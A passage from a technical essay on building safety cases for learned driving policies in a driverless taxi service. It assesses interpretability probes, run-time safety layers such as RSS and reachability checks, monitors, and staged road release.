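| 10,000 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 2.3% |

The policy with the fewest collisions had almost no probe gain at three seconds and a slight loss at four. The paper's main text describes the PPO policy's gain as largely stable across time horizons, which is true only for the smaller training sets. Jeon and colleagues suggest in the appendix that the policy increasingly concentrates on the near future and discards the rest. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the probes also had more training data in the larger runs, which could have helped the raw-input probe catch up. In either case, probe gain is a poor proxy for safety, because it fell while the driving improved.

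The network's own plans were much easier to decode. With 10,000 training scenes, the gain over raw input for the ego vehicle's future position was 28 to 34 points at every horizon.

An assessor should also check which inputs the policy received. The paper's list of the policy's observations includes each surrounding vehicle's goal but not its current position. The list is probably mistaken, but if it is accurate, the network received other drivers' destinations, which no real car can observe, and its predictions would provide little evidence about driving on a road.

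### Worse when alone, and late to notice

In another test, Jeon and colleagues removed vehicles at random from 10,000 unseen scenes. When the ego vehicle was alone, it left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, even though it had no other vehicles to avoid. The effect shrank with more training data. They conclude that the policies partly rely on other vehicles spuriously, probably because WOMD contains few scenes with a single car. The policy may, for example, use traffic as a clue to where the road goes.

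This may be the study's most useful result for the taxi company, and it didn't require looking inside the network. Anyone with the simulator can remove the other cars and count how often the policy drives off the road. The company should run this test before its taxis drive on empty streets.

The probes were more informative about collisions. For each square of the grid, Jeon and colleagues compared the probe's signal shortly before a crash with its average over whole episodes. An early rise near the other vehicle would suggest that the network had detected the danger in advance. For the imitation policy, the signal was weak and diffuse until the final second, when it concentrated near the ego vehicle. The PPO policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many squares had too few cases to analyse.

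A warning in the last second before a collision is of little use. If a car travelling at 50 km/h is one second from a stationary vehicle, and its brakes take half a second to engage and then slow it at 6 m/s², it still hits the vehicle at about 38 km/h.

The analysis covers only drives that ended in a crash, so it does not show that late recognition caused the crashes. If the signal rises just as late in conflicts where the policy avoids a crash, something else must explain why the others ended in one. The company could check this by running the same analysis on near misses. Meanwhile, the result is a good reason to build scenes in which another driver's intention is visible two or three seconds ahead and measure when the taxi starts to brake.

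### Changing a prediction inside the network

A probe finds a correlation. To test for cause and effect, Jeon and colleagues changed the network's apparent prediction about another vehicle and checked whether the ego vehicle's plan changed too. An early layer holds 128 numbers, $g_o$, for each surrounding vehicle $o$. The probe has learned a direction $w_l^s$ in this space for every grid square $l$ and future time $s$. The intervention pushes the vehicle's numbers towards a chosen square:

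$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} w_l^s$$

Here $S$ is the set of future times and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The rest of the network then runs as usual on the altered activations, and a second probe reads the ego vehicle's planned position from a later layer.

The researchers tested the PPO policy in 58 cases. In 53, they moved another vehicle's predicted position to create a conflict or open up space, and looked for a sensible change of plan. In the other five, they corrected a wrong prediction by the network. The plan changed in 32 of the 53 altered cases and all five corrected ones, for a total of 37 out of 58. The imitation policy's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases, and the plan of SMART, the learned traffic model, changed in 40 of 64.

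Jeon and colleagues conclude that predictions about other vehicles causally affect planning. This seems right, since a network that ignored those predictions would be unlikely to respond so often. But the policy responded in 37 of 58 cases (64%, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 75%), so it may respond in only half of such cases. The five corrections are too few to show that better predictions reliably repair a plan, because a method that worked 55% of the time would succeed in all five about one time in 20. Slowing down is the most important response for safety, and the PPO policy's plan slowed down in nine of the 16 cases that called for it.

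The study also doesn't report how often random changes alter the plan. Jeon and colleagues pushed some predictions towards randomly chosen squares but present the results only as examples. In some, the plan stayed the same, and in others it went wrong or zigzagged. If random pushes changed the plan in 40% of cases, the 64% would be much less impressive.

The biggest limitation is that the network was never tested by driving, even in a simulator. The second probe estimates what the network appears to plan, which may differ from the steering and acceleration it would choose. According to the paper, corrected predictions reduce collisions "in the internal representations", but this is weak evidence that they would reduce collisions in a simulator, and weaker evidence that they would do so on a road.

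### Why readable information may go unused

Suppose the last layer of a small network holds two numbers, $h_1$ for the gap to the car ahead and $h_2$ for a cyclist's speed, and computes

$$\text{acceleration} = 0.2\,h_1 + 0\,h_2 - 3.$$

A probe could read the cyclist's speed perfectly from $h_2$, yet the car would drive the same way whatever the cyclist did. Real networks carry plenty of information that has little or no effect on their output, because it was in the input and training didn't penalize keeping it. The Tartu policy's map included stop lines, for example, but hiding them hardly changed who gave way.

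A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may hold the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

*Saliency maps* highlight the inputs that most influence a decision, usually by calculating how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. This method can miss inputs that the decision depends on. Suppose a policy is already braking as hard as it can for a pedestrian five metres ahead. Moving the pedestrian by ten centimetres would not change the braking, so the map would show the pedestrian as unimportant, even though removing the pedestrian would release the brakes. A highlighted pedestrian can also mislead, because the map looks the same whether the policy is braking for the person or speeding up to pass in front.

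Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, favour studying trained networks directly. However, they acknowledge the shortcomings of saliency maps and warn that such methods often produce measures with "limited predictive power". One basic check is to replace the network's weights with random ones and redraw the map. If the new map looks much the same, the original reflects the scene rather than what the policy has learned.

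### Sparse autoencoders

To use a probe, the company has to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the policy's activations from a few active features at a time, can suggest concepts that nobody listed. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each feature will respond to only one.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained sparse autoencoders on a planner that takes in a front camera image, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. The features fell into four groups that matched the instruction with 98.3% accuracy, which is less surprising given that the instruction was one of the planner's inputs. The groups also separated slow from fast driving. The image accounted for 14.3% of the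 variation in the features directly, and for another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

A better test was to edit only the image. When the researchers turned a green light red in one scene, a few features changed sharply and the planned path switched from driving on to a full stop. They then strengthened individual features by hand. Strengthening a feature that had risen when they added a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian should have increased braking.

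The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between the two effects was 0.172, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that the whole evaluation was open-loop, meaning the planner proposed paths but never drove them. A feature that slightly increases braking in one frame might prevent a collision over the next three seconds or make no difference.

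The taxi company could run a cleaner version of this experiment because its policy receives a list of objects. Engineers can remove a pedestrian from that list without the other changes that image-editing software may introduce.

### Policies that people can read

A developer could train a policy that people can read in full instead of explaining a network. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) did this with decision trees in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*. Each branch compares one input with a threshold, such as whether the gap ahead is under ten metres. Each path ends in a short formula for steering or acceleration. They trained the trees by reinforcement learning, using the SAC algorithm.

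In four simulated driving tasks, trees with 16 leaves and two inputs per formula used 125 to 205 numbers. They came within about 5% of the score of networks with 69,000 to 83,000 weights in three tasks and beat the network in the fourth. The paper's headline claim of up to 33% improvement is less solid because it compares the tree with the average of three networks, one of which had only 221 weights. The tree beat the best of the three by 3%.

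These tasks were far simpler than city driving. One was keeping to a curving lane using 12 inputs, and the others were smoothing traffic on ring roads and a figure of eight. Jeon and colleagues' policy receives about 3,600 numbers, judging by their list of observations, and most of these describe points on the road map. A branch that tests whether the 37th road point is more than four metres to the left is readable but explains little. Poupart and colleagues argue that models designed to be readable scale poorly and often perform worse.

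A readable policy would make some checks much stronger. If the policy were a decision tree with 16 leaves, an engineer could verify that no path leads to acceleration when the gap ahead is below a set distance. This check would cover every possible input, which no probe can do. However, it would only guarantee what the policy commands and would not rule out collisions.

### Do behavioural tests suffice?

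Researchers disagree about whether a safety case needs evidence of this kind. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) argue in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that explanations can improve safety as well as public trust. They describe an experiment in which a sticker made a Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph and speed up. If the car had displayed its reason, someone on board might have intervened. They also consider a driverless car that hits a girl with no witnesses. A record of the car's actions and explanations could help investigators establish the cause.

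Support is also strong in medicine. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes making explainability a "core safety function" in British hospitals. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) cites an intensive-care study in which explanations helped to check a model that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. These arguments transfer only partly to driving, because a doctor can read an explanation and overrule the model before anyone acts on its output, while a passenger in a driverless taxi has a second or two to react and may have no controls.

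The case for relying on behavioural evidence rests mostly on practice. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned emergency-braking component that detects pedestrians, although the component's models do not explain their outputs. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) predicts that assurance will require statistical arguments about the failures that remain, but it does not endorse testing alone because it holds that no single category of evidence would normally be enough.

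Whether an explanation of a model's behaviour can serve as evidence depends mainly on whether anyone can show that it is correct. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accepts that a precise explanation could give a certification authority confidence, but says that concrete methods for proving one correct are still lacking. Atakishiyev and colleagues showed that a model can explain something that did not happen. When they asked a video model why a car was turning left, it replied that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic, although the car was turning right. The model was interpreting a video, so even a correct answer would not have shown how the driving policy made its decision.

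The best argument for using evidence about mechanisms is that tests cover only the scenes a company has run. If the company knows that its policy slows because it predicts that another car will cut in, it has some reason to expect the same behaviour on a street it never tested. However, the company can establish the mechanism only in a sample of scenes, and the mechanism may fail on the new street. The main safety claim therefore has to rest on behavioural tests.

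Finding a shortcut in a policy is stronger evidence than finding a sound mechanism, because a proven shortcut shows how the policy can fail, while a proven sound mechanism doesn't rule out shortcuts elsewhere. The company can measure how much a clean result should raise confidence by planting faults in copies of the policy, as it did to check its search for failures. If an interpretability method finds no fault in 18 of 20 sound copies but also finds none in nine of 20 faulty ones, a clean result is only twice as likely from a sound policy as from a faulty one. An assessor who began with even odds should then be about 67% confident that the policy is free of that kind of fault.

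### Testing the claim that a policy anticipates cut-ins

If the company wants its safety case to state that "the policy anticipates cut-ins", it should turn that claim into a pre-registered test rather than just attach a probe result to it. Before anyone runs a scene, the company should give the separate test team a written plan that includes the result that would defeat the claim. Safety cases are usually diagrammed in Goal Structuring Notation, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that the notation gives limited guidance on whether evidence is sufficient.

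The plan has to define "anticipates". In the earlier cut-in example, slowing gently for one second before the other car moved in would have prevented the crash. Adding half a second for the brakes to take hold gives a lead time of 1.5 seconds. This figure is an assumption for the example, not an established standard.

The cut-in also has to be predictable that early. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane is 0.85 metres from the line. If it moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, it reaches the line after 1.7 seconds, but at 1 m/s it takes 0.85 seconds. The company therefore limits the claim to cut-ins with a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s or less, and uses ordinary collision tests for faster ones.

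Jeon and colleagues' grid would be too coarse for this test. Its squares are 12.5 metres wide, so a car can often change lanes without leaving its square. The company needs a probe for whether the other car will enter the taxi's lane. It should train this probe, and choose the layer and strength of the intervention, on scenes it will not use in the test.

The test uses 100 cut-ins from different recordings, and the simulator runs each one four times. The first run is the plain cut-in, and the second is a matched drive in which the other car stays in its lane. In the third, the program erases the predicted cut-in from the network by pushing its activations towards "stays in its lane" at every step until the other car reaches the line. The fourth uses a push of the same size in a random direction. The taxi drives in all four runs, so its actions change what it observes next. *RoboIRS* (2026)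 is a possible model for this because it steers trained robot policies while they act, using a linear classifier trained on successful and failed runs.

A scene passes only if it meets all four conditions.

| Check | Condition for a pass | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | The probe reports the cut-in at least 1.5 seconds before the car reaches the line, and reports none in the matched drive | The network registers the car too late, or expects cut-ins that never come |
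| Early response | When the car reaches the line, the taxi is at least 1 m/s slower than in the matched drive | The network holds the information but the policy does not act on it |
| Causal check | Erasing the prediction removes at least half of this slowing | The taxi slows for some other reason |
| Control | The random push removes less than a quarter of the slowing | Any disturbance upsets the driving |

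The company wants to claim that the policy anticipates more than 80% of gradual cut-ins, and sets the pass mark at 87 of the 100 scenes. A policy with a true rate of 80% would reach that mark less than 5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 90% would reach it about 88% of the time. If 14 or more scenes fail, the company must remove the claim from the safety case. It may not drop inconvenient scenes or try another layer and recount on the same 100 scenes.

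A failed causal check would not prove that the policy can't anticipate cut-ins, because the network may encode the same prediction somewhere the intervention did not reach. But the company claimed that the policy can anticipate them, so it has to supply the evidence.

If the policy passes, the company can write that, in the simulated conditions tested, release 1.0 slows in advance for most gradual cut-ins by a single car because it predicts them. The policy could still miss almost one gradual cut-in in five, and the test doesn't measure how many of those would end in a collision. Retraining rearranges the network's activations, so the old probe may give meaningless results on release 1.1. The company would have to train a new probe and repeat the test on fresh scenes.

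## Limiting the policy on the road and releasing it in stages

A policy could pass every test and still do something dangerous on a street that no test included. The last leaf of the taxi company's claim tree therefore covers the components that limit the policy while it drives, chiefly the run-time safety layer.

Nobody can test a network on every possible input, but a layer that applies a few equations of motion can be simple enough to verify with a mathematical proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives such proofs for two cars in one lane, whether one follows the other or they meet head-on. Such a proof holds for any policy because it doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions. But the safety case then depends on the layer's assumptions about perception, brakes and other drivers.

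### Checking an action against everything others could do

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, trained a PPO policy on 5.1 hours of traffic recorded on German motorways. The policy chooses between changing lane and carrying on, and the layer limits its choice in four steps:

1. Predict every position that each other vehicle could reach in the next few seconds, given the laws of physics and some traffic rules, such as no reversing on a motorway.
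2. Plan a path for each action and add full braking at the end.
3. Discard any action whose path could overlap with another vehicle's possible positions, or that would leave the car unable to stay safe afterwards. The policy chooses from the rest.
4. If no action remains, hand over to a verified cruise controller that keeps a safe distance in the current lane.

The predicted areas grow quickly. If a car at 50 km/h can brake or accelerate at up to 11.5 m/s², two seconds later it could be anywhere from 8 to 51 metres further on. Assuming that it won't exceed a 50 km/h limit by more than 20% reduces the upper end to 33 metres. Such assumptions about traffic rules make the method practical, but the guarantee depends on other drivers behaving as assumed.

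Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* extended the method to policies that output continuous steering and acceleration. Their layer changes the policy's plan to the nearest safe one. Each plan lasts two seconds and must end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. The car replans every 0.4 seconds. If it finds no new safe plan, it continues with the previous one, which the layer has already checked.

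The trained policy never caused a collision in training, but three details limit what we can conclude from this. The researchers removed 16.5% of the 2,816 recorded motorway scenes because the layer found no safe plan from the starting position, but a taxi on the road could still encounter such situations. When they tested the layer with random actions, 11.5% of scenes ended in collisions, which they attributed to other vehicles. The computation also took 473 milliseconds on average, longer than the 400 milliseconds between plans, although they expect faster code to reduce this.

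### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) needs much less computation. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. A car following another in the same lane must keep a distance of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

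or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a$ for the whole response time and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$.

Intel's *Parameter Discussion* suggests starting values of $\rho = 1$ s, $a = 3.5$ m/s², $b_{\min} = 4$ m/s² and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². With both cars at 50 km/h, the distance is 13.9 + 1.8 + 37.8 − 12.1, or about 41 metres, compared with the customary gap of 25 metres in German cities. Most of the excess comes from assuming that the rear car accelerates before it brakes. Without that assumption, the distance is 26 metres.

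When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within time $\rho$ and then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. A driver who merges 25 metres ahead of the taxi at the same speed would trigger this braking, even if neither car was in danger. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, these responses can be quite harsh.

Following distances described as "safe" can differ widely. Krasowski and colleagues' formula uses a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and braking of 11.5 m/s² for both cars, which gives 4.4 metres at 50 km/h, about a ninth of the RSS distance. If the taxi can brake at only 6 m/s² while the car ahead brakes at 11.5 m/s², the taxi needs 12 metres. The company should therefore calculate the distance from the braking it measured on its own test track.

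The RSS formula also fails when the rear car can brake harder than the one in front. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* (Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues, 2022) aims to correct this. Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² one second later without accelerating first. The formula gives a safe distance of 1.8 metres because it compares only where the cars stop. But the distance between them would need to shrink by four metres before it widened again, so they would collide while both were still moving.

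Weather and hills add uncertainty. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) conclude that allowing for the worst variation can severely restrict what a car may do, and that in some situations no guarantee is possible.

### What the guarantees assume and what they cost

A third approach lets a simpler, rule-based controller take over when the learned one gets into difficulty. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tested such a system with faults in obstacle detection. When the safety layer passed its verified obstacles to the planner early enough, the planner could change lanes instead of making an emergency stop, and it completed 29 of 39 nuPlan runs. In CARLA, the planner replanned too late or not at all, and every run ended early.

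| | Set-based checking | RSS | Rule-based takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception must | Report every relevant road user, with small errors | Report every relevant road user, with small errors | Detect obstacles even when the learned system misses them |
| Brakes must | Deliver the assumed maximum | Deliver at least $b_{\min}$ | Stop the car from wherever the controller takes over |
| Other drivers must | Obey the traffic rules used in the prediction | Stay within the assumed limits on braking and acceleration | Move roughly as the controller projects |
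| Main cost | Fewer completed trips and heavy computation | Large gaps and braking for harmless merges | Emergency stops and unfinished trips |

If the layer gets the same list of objects as the policy, neither can respond to a pedestrian missing from that list. The company can reduce this risk by giving the layer a separate detector, for example one that stops the car for any solid object in its path. But a second detector adds false alarms.

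Collisions caused by needless braking have to count towards the acceptable collision rate. If, to use invented figures, the layer brakes hard for no reason once every 100 km, and one such stop in 10,000 causes a rear-end collision, the layer causes one crash per million kilometres. That would be a large part of the rate allowed to a fleet that has to match careful drivers.

### Alarms that do not help

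The company also needs to detect when a taxi has left the conditions that the safety evidence covers. An *out-of-distribution monitor* estimates how different the current scene is from the training data, for example by measuring its distance from stored scenes or how much the outputs of several networks differ. Unfamiliar scenes are often harmless, so the monitor might raise an alarm for a carnival float on a closed side street. It might also miss a familiar danger, such as an ordinary car about to run a red light.

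Published results for safety monitors are discouraging. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), existing monitors flagged at most four of nine unsafe driving plans. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes two simulated encounters in which warnings had no effect. In one, an RSS check triggered a braking request for animals crossing the road, but the system kept the planner's original path because it had a higher score, and the car hit the animals. In the other, a monitor could intervene only after registering high uncertainty in three consecutive updates. The warning didn't last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian.

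No score should therefore be able to override the safety layer's decision. The company also has to show that acting on a monitor's alarms improves the outcome. *RESCUE* (2026) tested this for learned robot policies, and in its two main tests with strong policies could not show that any monitor did better than never intervening. The company can rerun the scene of each alarm in simulation, with and without the intervention, and count how often intervening prevents a collision and how often it causes one. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also weighs a monitor's safety gain against the loss of availability, since a taxi that stops at every doubtful detection is of little use.

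### Training with the layer and without it

Krasowski and colleagues also tested the layer when it was present only during training or only afterwards. They trained one network with a short-term memory and one without, and counted only the collisions caused by the car the network was driving.

| Training | Collisions with the layer off | Collisions with the layer on | Goals reached with the layer on |
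|---|---|---|---|
| Without the layer, network with memory | 1.3% | 0% | 87% |
| Without the layer, no memory | 0.8% | 0% | 87% |
| With the layer, network with memory | 23% | 0% | 87.5% |
| With the layer, no memory | 27% | 0% | 75.4% |

The policies trained with the layer depended on it. It had blocked every dangerous action in training, so they never received the penalty for a crash or learned to avoid one. The policies trained without the layer drove safely when it overrode them, but they reached only 87% of their goals, down from 95–97%.

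This dependence weakens the safety case because the layer may miss the same dangers as the policy. Suppose the layer misses one dangerous action in 100, independently of the policy's mistakes. A policy that would crash in 1% of scenes on its own then crashes in 0.01%, and one that would crash in 25% crashes in 0.25%. If the layer and the policy use the same object list, they will tend to fail in the same scenes, and both crash rates will be higher.

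For a policy trained in simulation, the main advantage of including the layer is that the policy learns in fewer steps. The layer cut the number of training steps from three million to one million, but each step took about 49 times as long, so training took about 16 times as long overall. The company would do better to train mostly without the layer, then add some training with it in which every override reduces the reward. This second phase matters because an override can leave the taxi in a position the policy seldom puts it in, such as stationary just behind an obstacle. If the policy keeps commanding the taxi to move off from there, the layer will brake again and again. The company should start some test scenes immediately after an override, and report collision rates with the layer on and off.

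### Limits built into the policy

Developers can also remove extreme actions from the policy's choices. The usual simulators let a policy switch from full braking to full throttle in a tenth of a second. *Comfort by Construction* reports that policies allowed to do this exceeded the limits of even aggressive human driving on more than a quarter of their steps. At worst, their jerk was about 46 times the limit.

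The simplest remedy is to clip each excessive command to the nearest permitted one, but at high speed the permitted steering range is so narrow that clipping turns many of the policy's 91 actions into the same command. The researchers instead calculate the permitted range of acceleration and steering at every step and spread all 91 actions across it. The middle action normally repeats the previous command, and the policy receives the current limits as inputs. The researchers trained each version with PPO for two billion steps on WOMD scenes.

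| Limits | Goals reached | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive driver, clipped | 96.8% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Aggressive driver, spread | 96.9% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Normal driver, spread | 92.7% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

The paper describes the loss of performance as small, which is fair for reaching goals, but collisions more than tripled. Part of the original policy's low collision rate evidently came from swerves and stops that no passenger would accept. The comfort limits are tighter than what the tyres allow, so a real taxi could avoid some of the extra collisions by braking harder. The fallback manoeuvre must therefore be exempt from these limits.

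### Editing the policy only where it fails

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, leave the original network unchanged and add a second one that corrects its output in some situations:

$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the original policy's output in situation $s$, $\delta(s)$ is a correction learned with PPO, and $g(s)$ is a gate that is either 0 or 1. One network estimates whether the original policy would stay safe from $s$ ($F$), and another estimates whether a correction could bring the car back to a situation the original policy can handle ($G$). The gate opens when $F$ falls below 0.3 and $G$ is at least 0.1, and closes when $F$ rises above 0.9.

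They tested the method in 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The original policy had collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them.

| | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios kept safe | Unsafe scenarios afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy editing | 117 of 244 (48.0%) | 1,451 of 1,464 (99.1%) | 140 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 111 of 244 (45.5%) | 871 of 1,464 (59.5%) | 726 |

Ordinary retraining repaired almost as many failures as editing but caused 593 new ones. Editing caused 13, so its net reduction in unsafe scenarios was 43%, a little less than the 48% in the paper's summary.

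Guan and Li prove that the edited policy stays safe after any disturbance from which recovery is possible, but they assume exact knowledge of which situations are recoverable. In practice, the two networks estimate this from simulated drives of limited length, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the real system. Guan and Li also count only collisions and departures from the drivable area as unsafe. In their detailed example, the edited policy avoids a car from the side by speeding up toward a red light. An assessor would need to check that such a repair had not replaced a collision with a traffic violation.

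### From silent running to an empty driver's seat

The company can release the policy in three stages, each exposing the public to more risk than the last. The conditions below are examples, and the company should set its own before each stage begins.

| Stage | What permits the next stage | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running: a person drives while the policy computes actions that the car ignores | Delays and perception errors stay within the limits assumed in simulation | The policy proposes a dangerous action that the layer would have allowed |
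| Supervised driving: the policy drives and a safety driver can take over | 100,000 km without a takeover that prevented a collision | Braking or other drivers' behaviour falls outside the layer's assumptions |
| Driverless service in a small area | No at-fault injury, and rates of hard braking and intervention no higher than predicted | Any collision or near miss that the safety case had ruled out |

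Silent running, in which the policy computes its actions while a human drives, tests the sensors, computers and timing at almost no risk, but it can't measure the policy's collision rate. If the policy would have braked and the human didn't, the recording from then on doesn't show what the policy would have faced. Engineers can continue from that moment in simulation, with traffic that reacts to the policy's actions.

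Supervised driving shows how other people respond to the policy. The usual measure is the number of *disengagements*, the times the safety driver takes over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a developer can lower this number by choosing easy roads, and that near-accidents may not predict the rarest accidents. Cautious drivers also take over when nothing would have happened. The company should therefore rerun each takeover in simulation without the driver's action and count only those that end in a collision or near miss.

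By the rule of three, 100,000 km without a necessary takeover shows only that such takeovers occur less than once per 33,000 km. Twenty supervised cars driving 160 km a day would cover that distance in a month, but they would need a year to drive the 1.2 million km required for a comparison with human police-reported crashes, and the result would still partly reflect the safety driver's skill. Ten driverless taxis would need two years to cover the same distance. The first driverless stage therefore has to begin before road statistics can support the main claim, so it relies on the simulation evidence and the safety layer.

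### Has a policy of this kind driven on public roads?

No one appears to have published a public-road test of a PPO policy trained in simulators built from driving logs, though a company may have run one without publishing the result. The Gigaflow and Tartu policies, which were trained without driving logs, have driven only in simulation, and Sisask and colleagues describe their results as a step towards real traffic.

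### What a new set of weights does to the evidence

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing even one line of planning software means restarting the count of test miles, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new fault. Retraining changes every weight in the network, and Guan and Li report 593 new failures after retraining that was meant to make the policy safer.

| Evidence for release 1.0 | What happens to it in release 1.1 |
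|---|---|
| Brake and delay measurements | Still valid for the same vehicle |
| Proof of the safety layer | Still valid if the layer and its assumptions are unchanged |
| Hazard categories and their local frequency | Still valid for the same streets |
| Recorded perception errors | Still valid for the same sensors and software |
| Calculations of what the reward favours | Still valid for the same reward, but the paired scenes need new runs |
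| Simulator validity | Needs new paired runs with the new policy |
| Collision rate, failure search and internal probes | Need complete new tests on fresh scenes |
| Kilometres driven on the road | Support the company's release process, but not the new policy's crash rate |

A simulator that is valid for one driving policy may not be valid for a new one, which is easy to overlook because the simulator itself has not changed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a new policy that occasionally does something odd and confuses human drivers. A simulator might have predicted the old policy's accident rate very accurately without modeling this confusion, because the old policy never caused it.

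After release 1.1 passes the simulated tests, it should go back to silent running. Engineers can run it and the earlier release on the same live inputs and examine the moments when the two choose different actions. If the differences are few and harmless, a shorter supervised stage may be enough. Agreement on recorded inputs can't replace closed-loop tests, though, because small differences in steering add up.

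Road data can also change the claim even when the policy stays the same. In the earlier importance-sampling example, the company estimated two failures per million scenes by assuming ten close cut-ins per 100,000. If its taxis record 40 per 100,000, the estimate rises to eight failures per million. If that exceeds the policy's share of the acceptable risk, the company must keep release 1.0 off the streets where most of the cut-ins happen until a better release has passed the same stages. The taxis' recordings are especially valuable because they show how people react to the taxi itself, which WOMD cannot. The company should divide them between training and testing before any developer looks at them.
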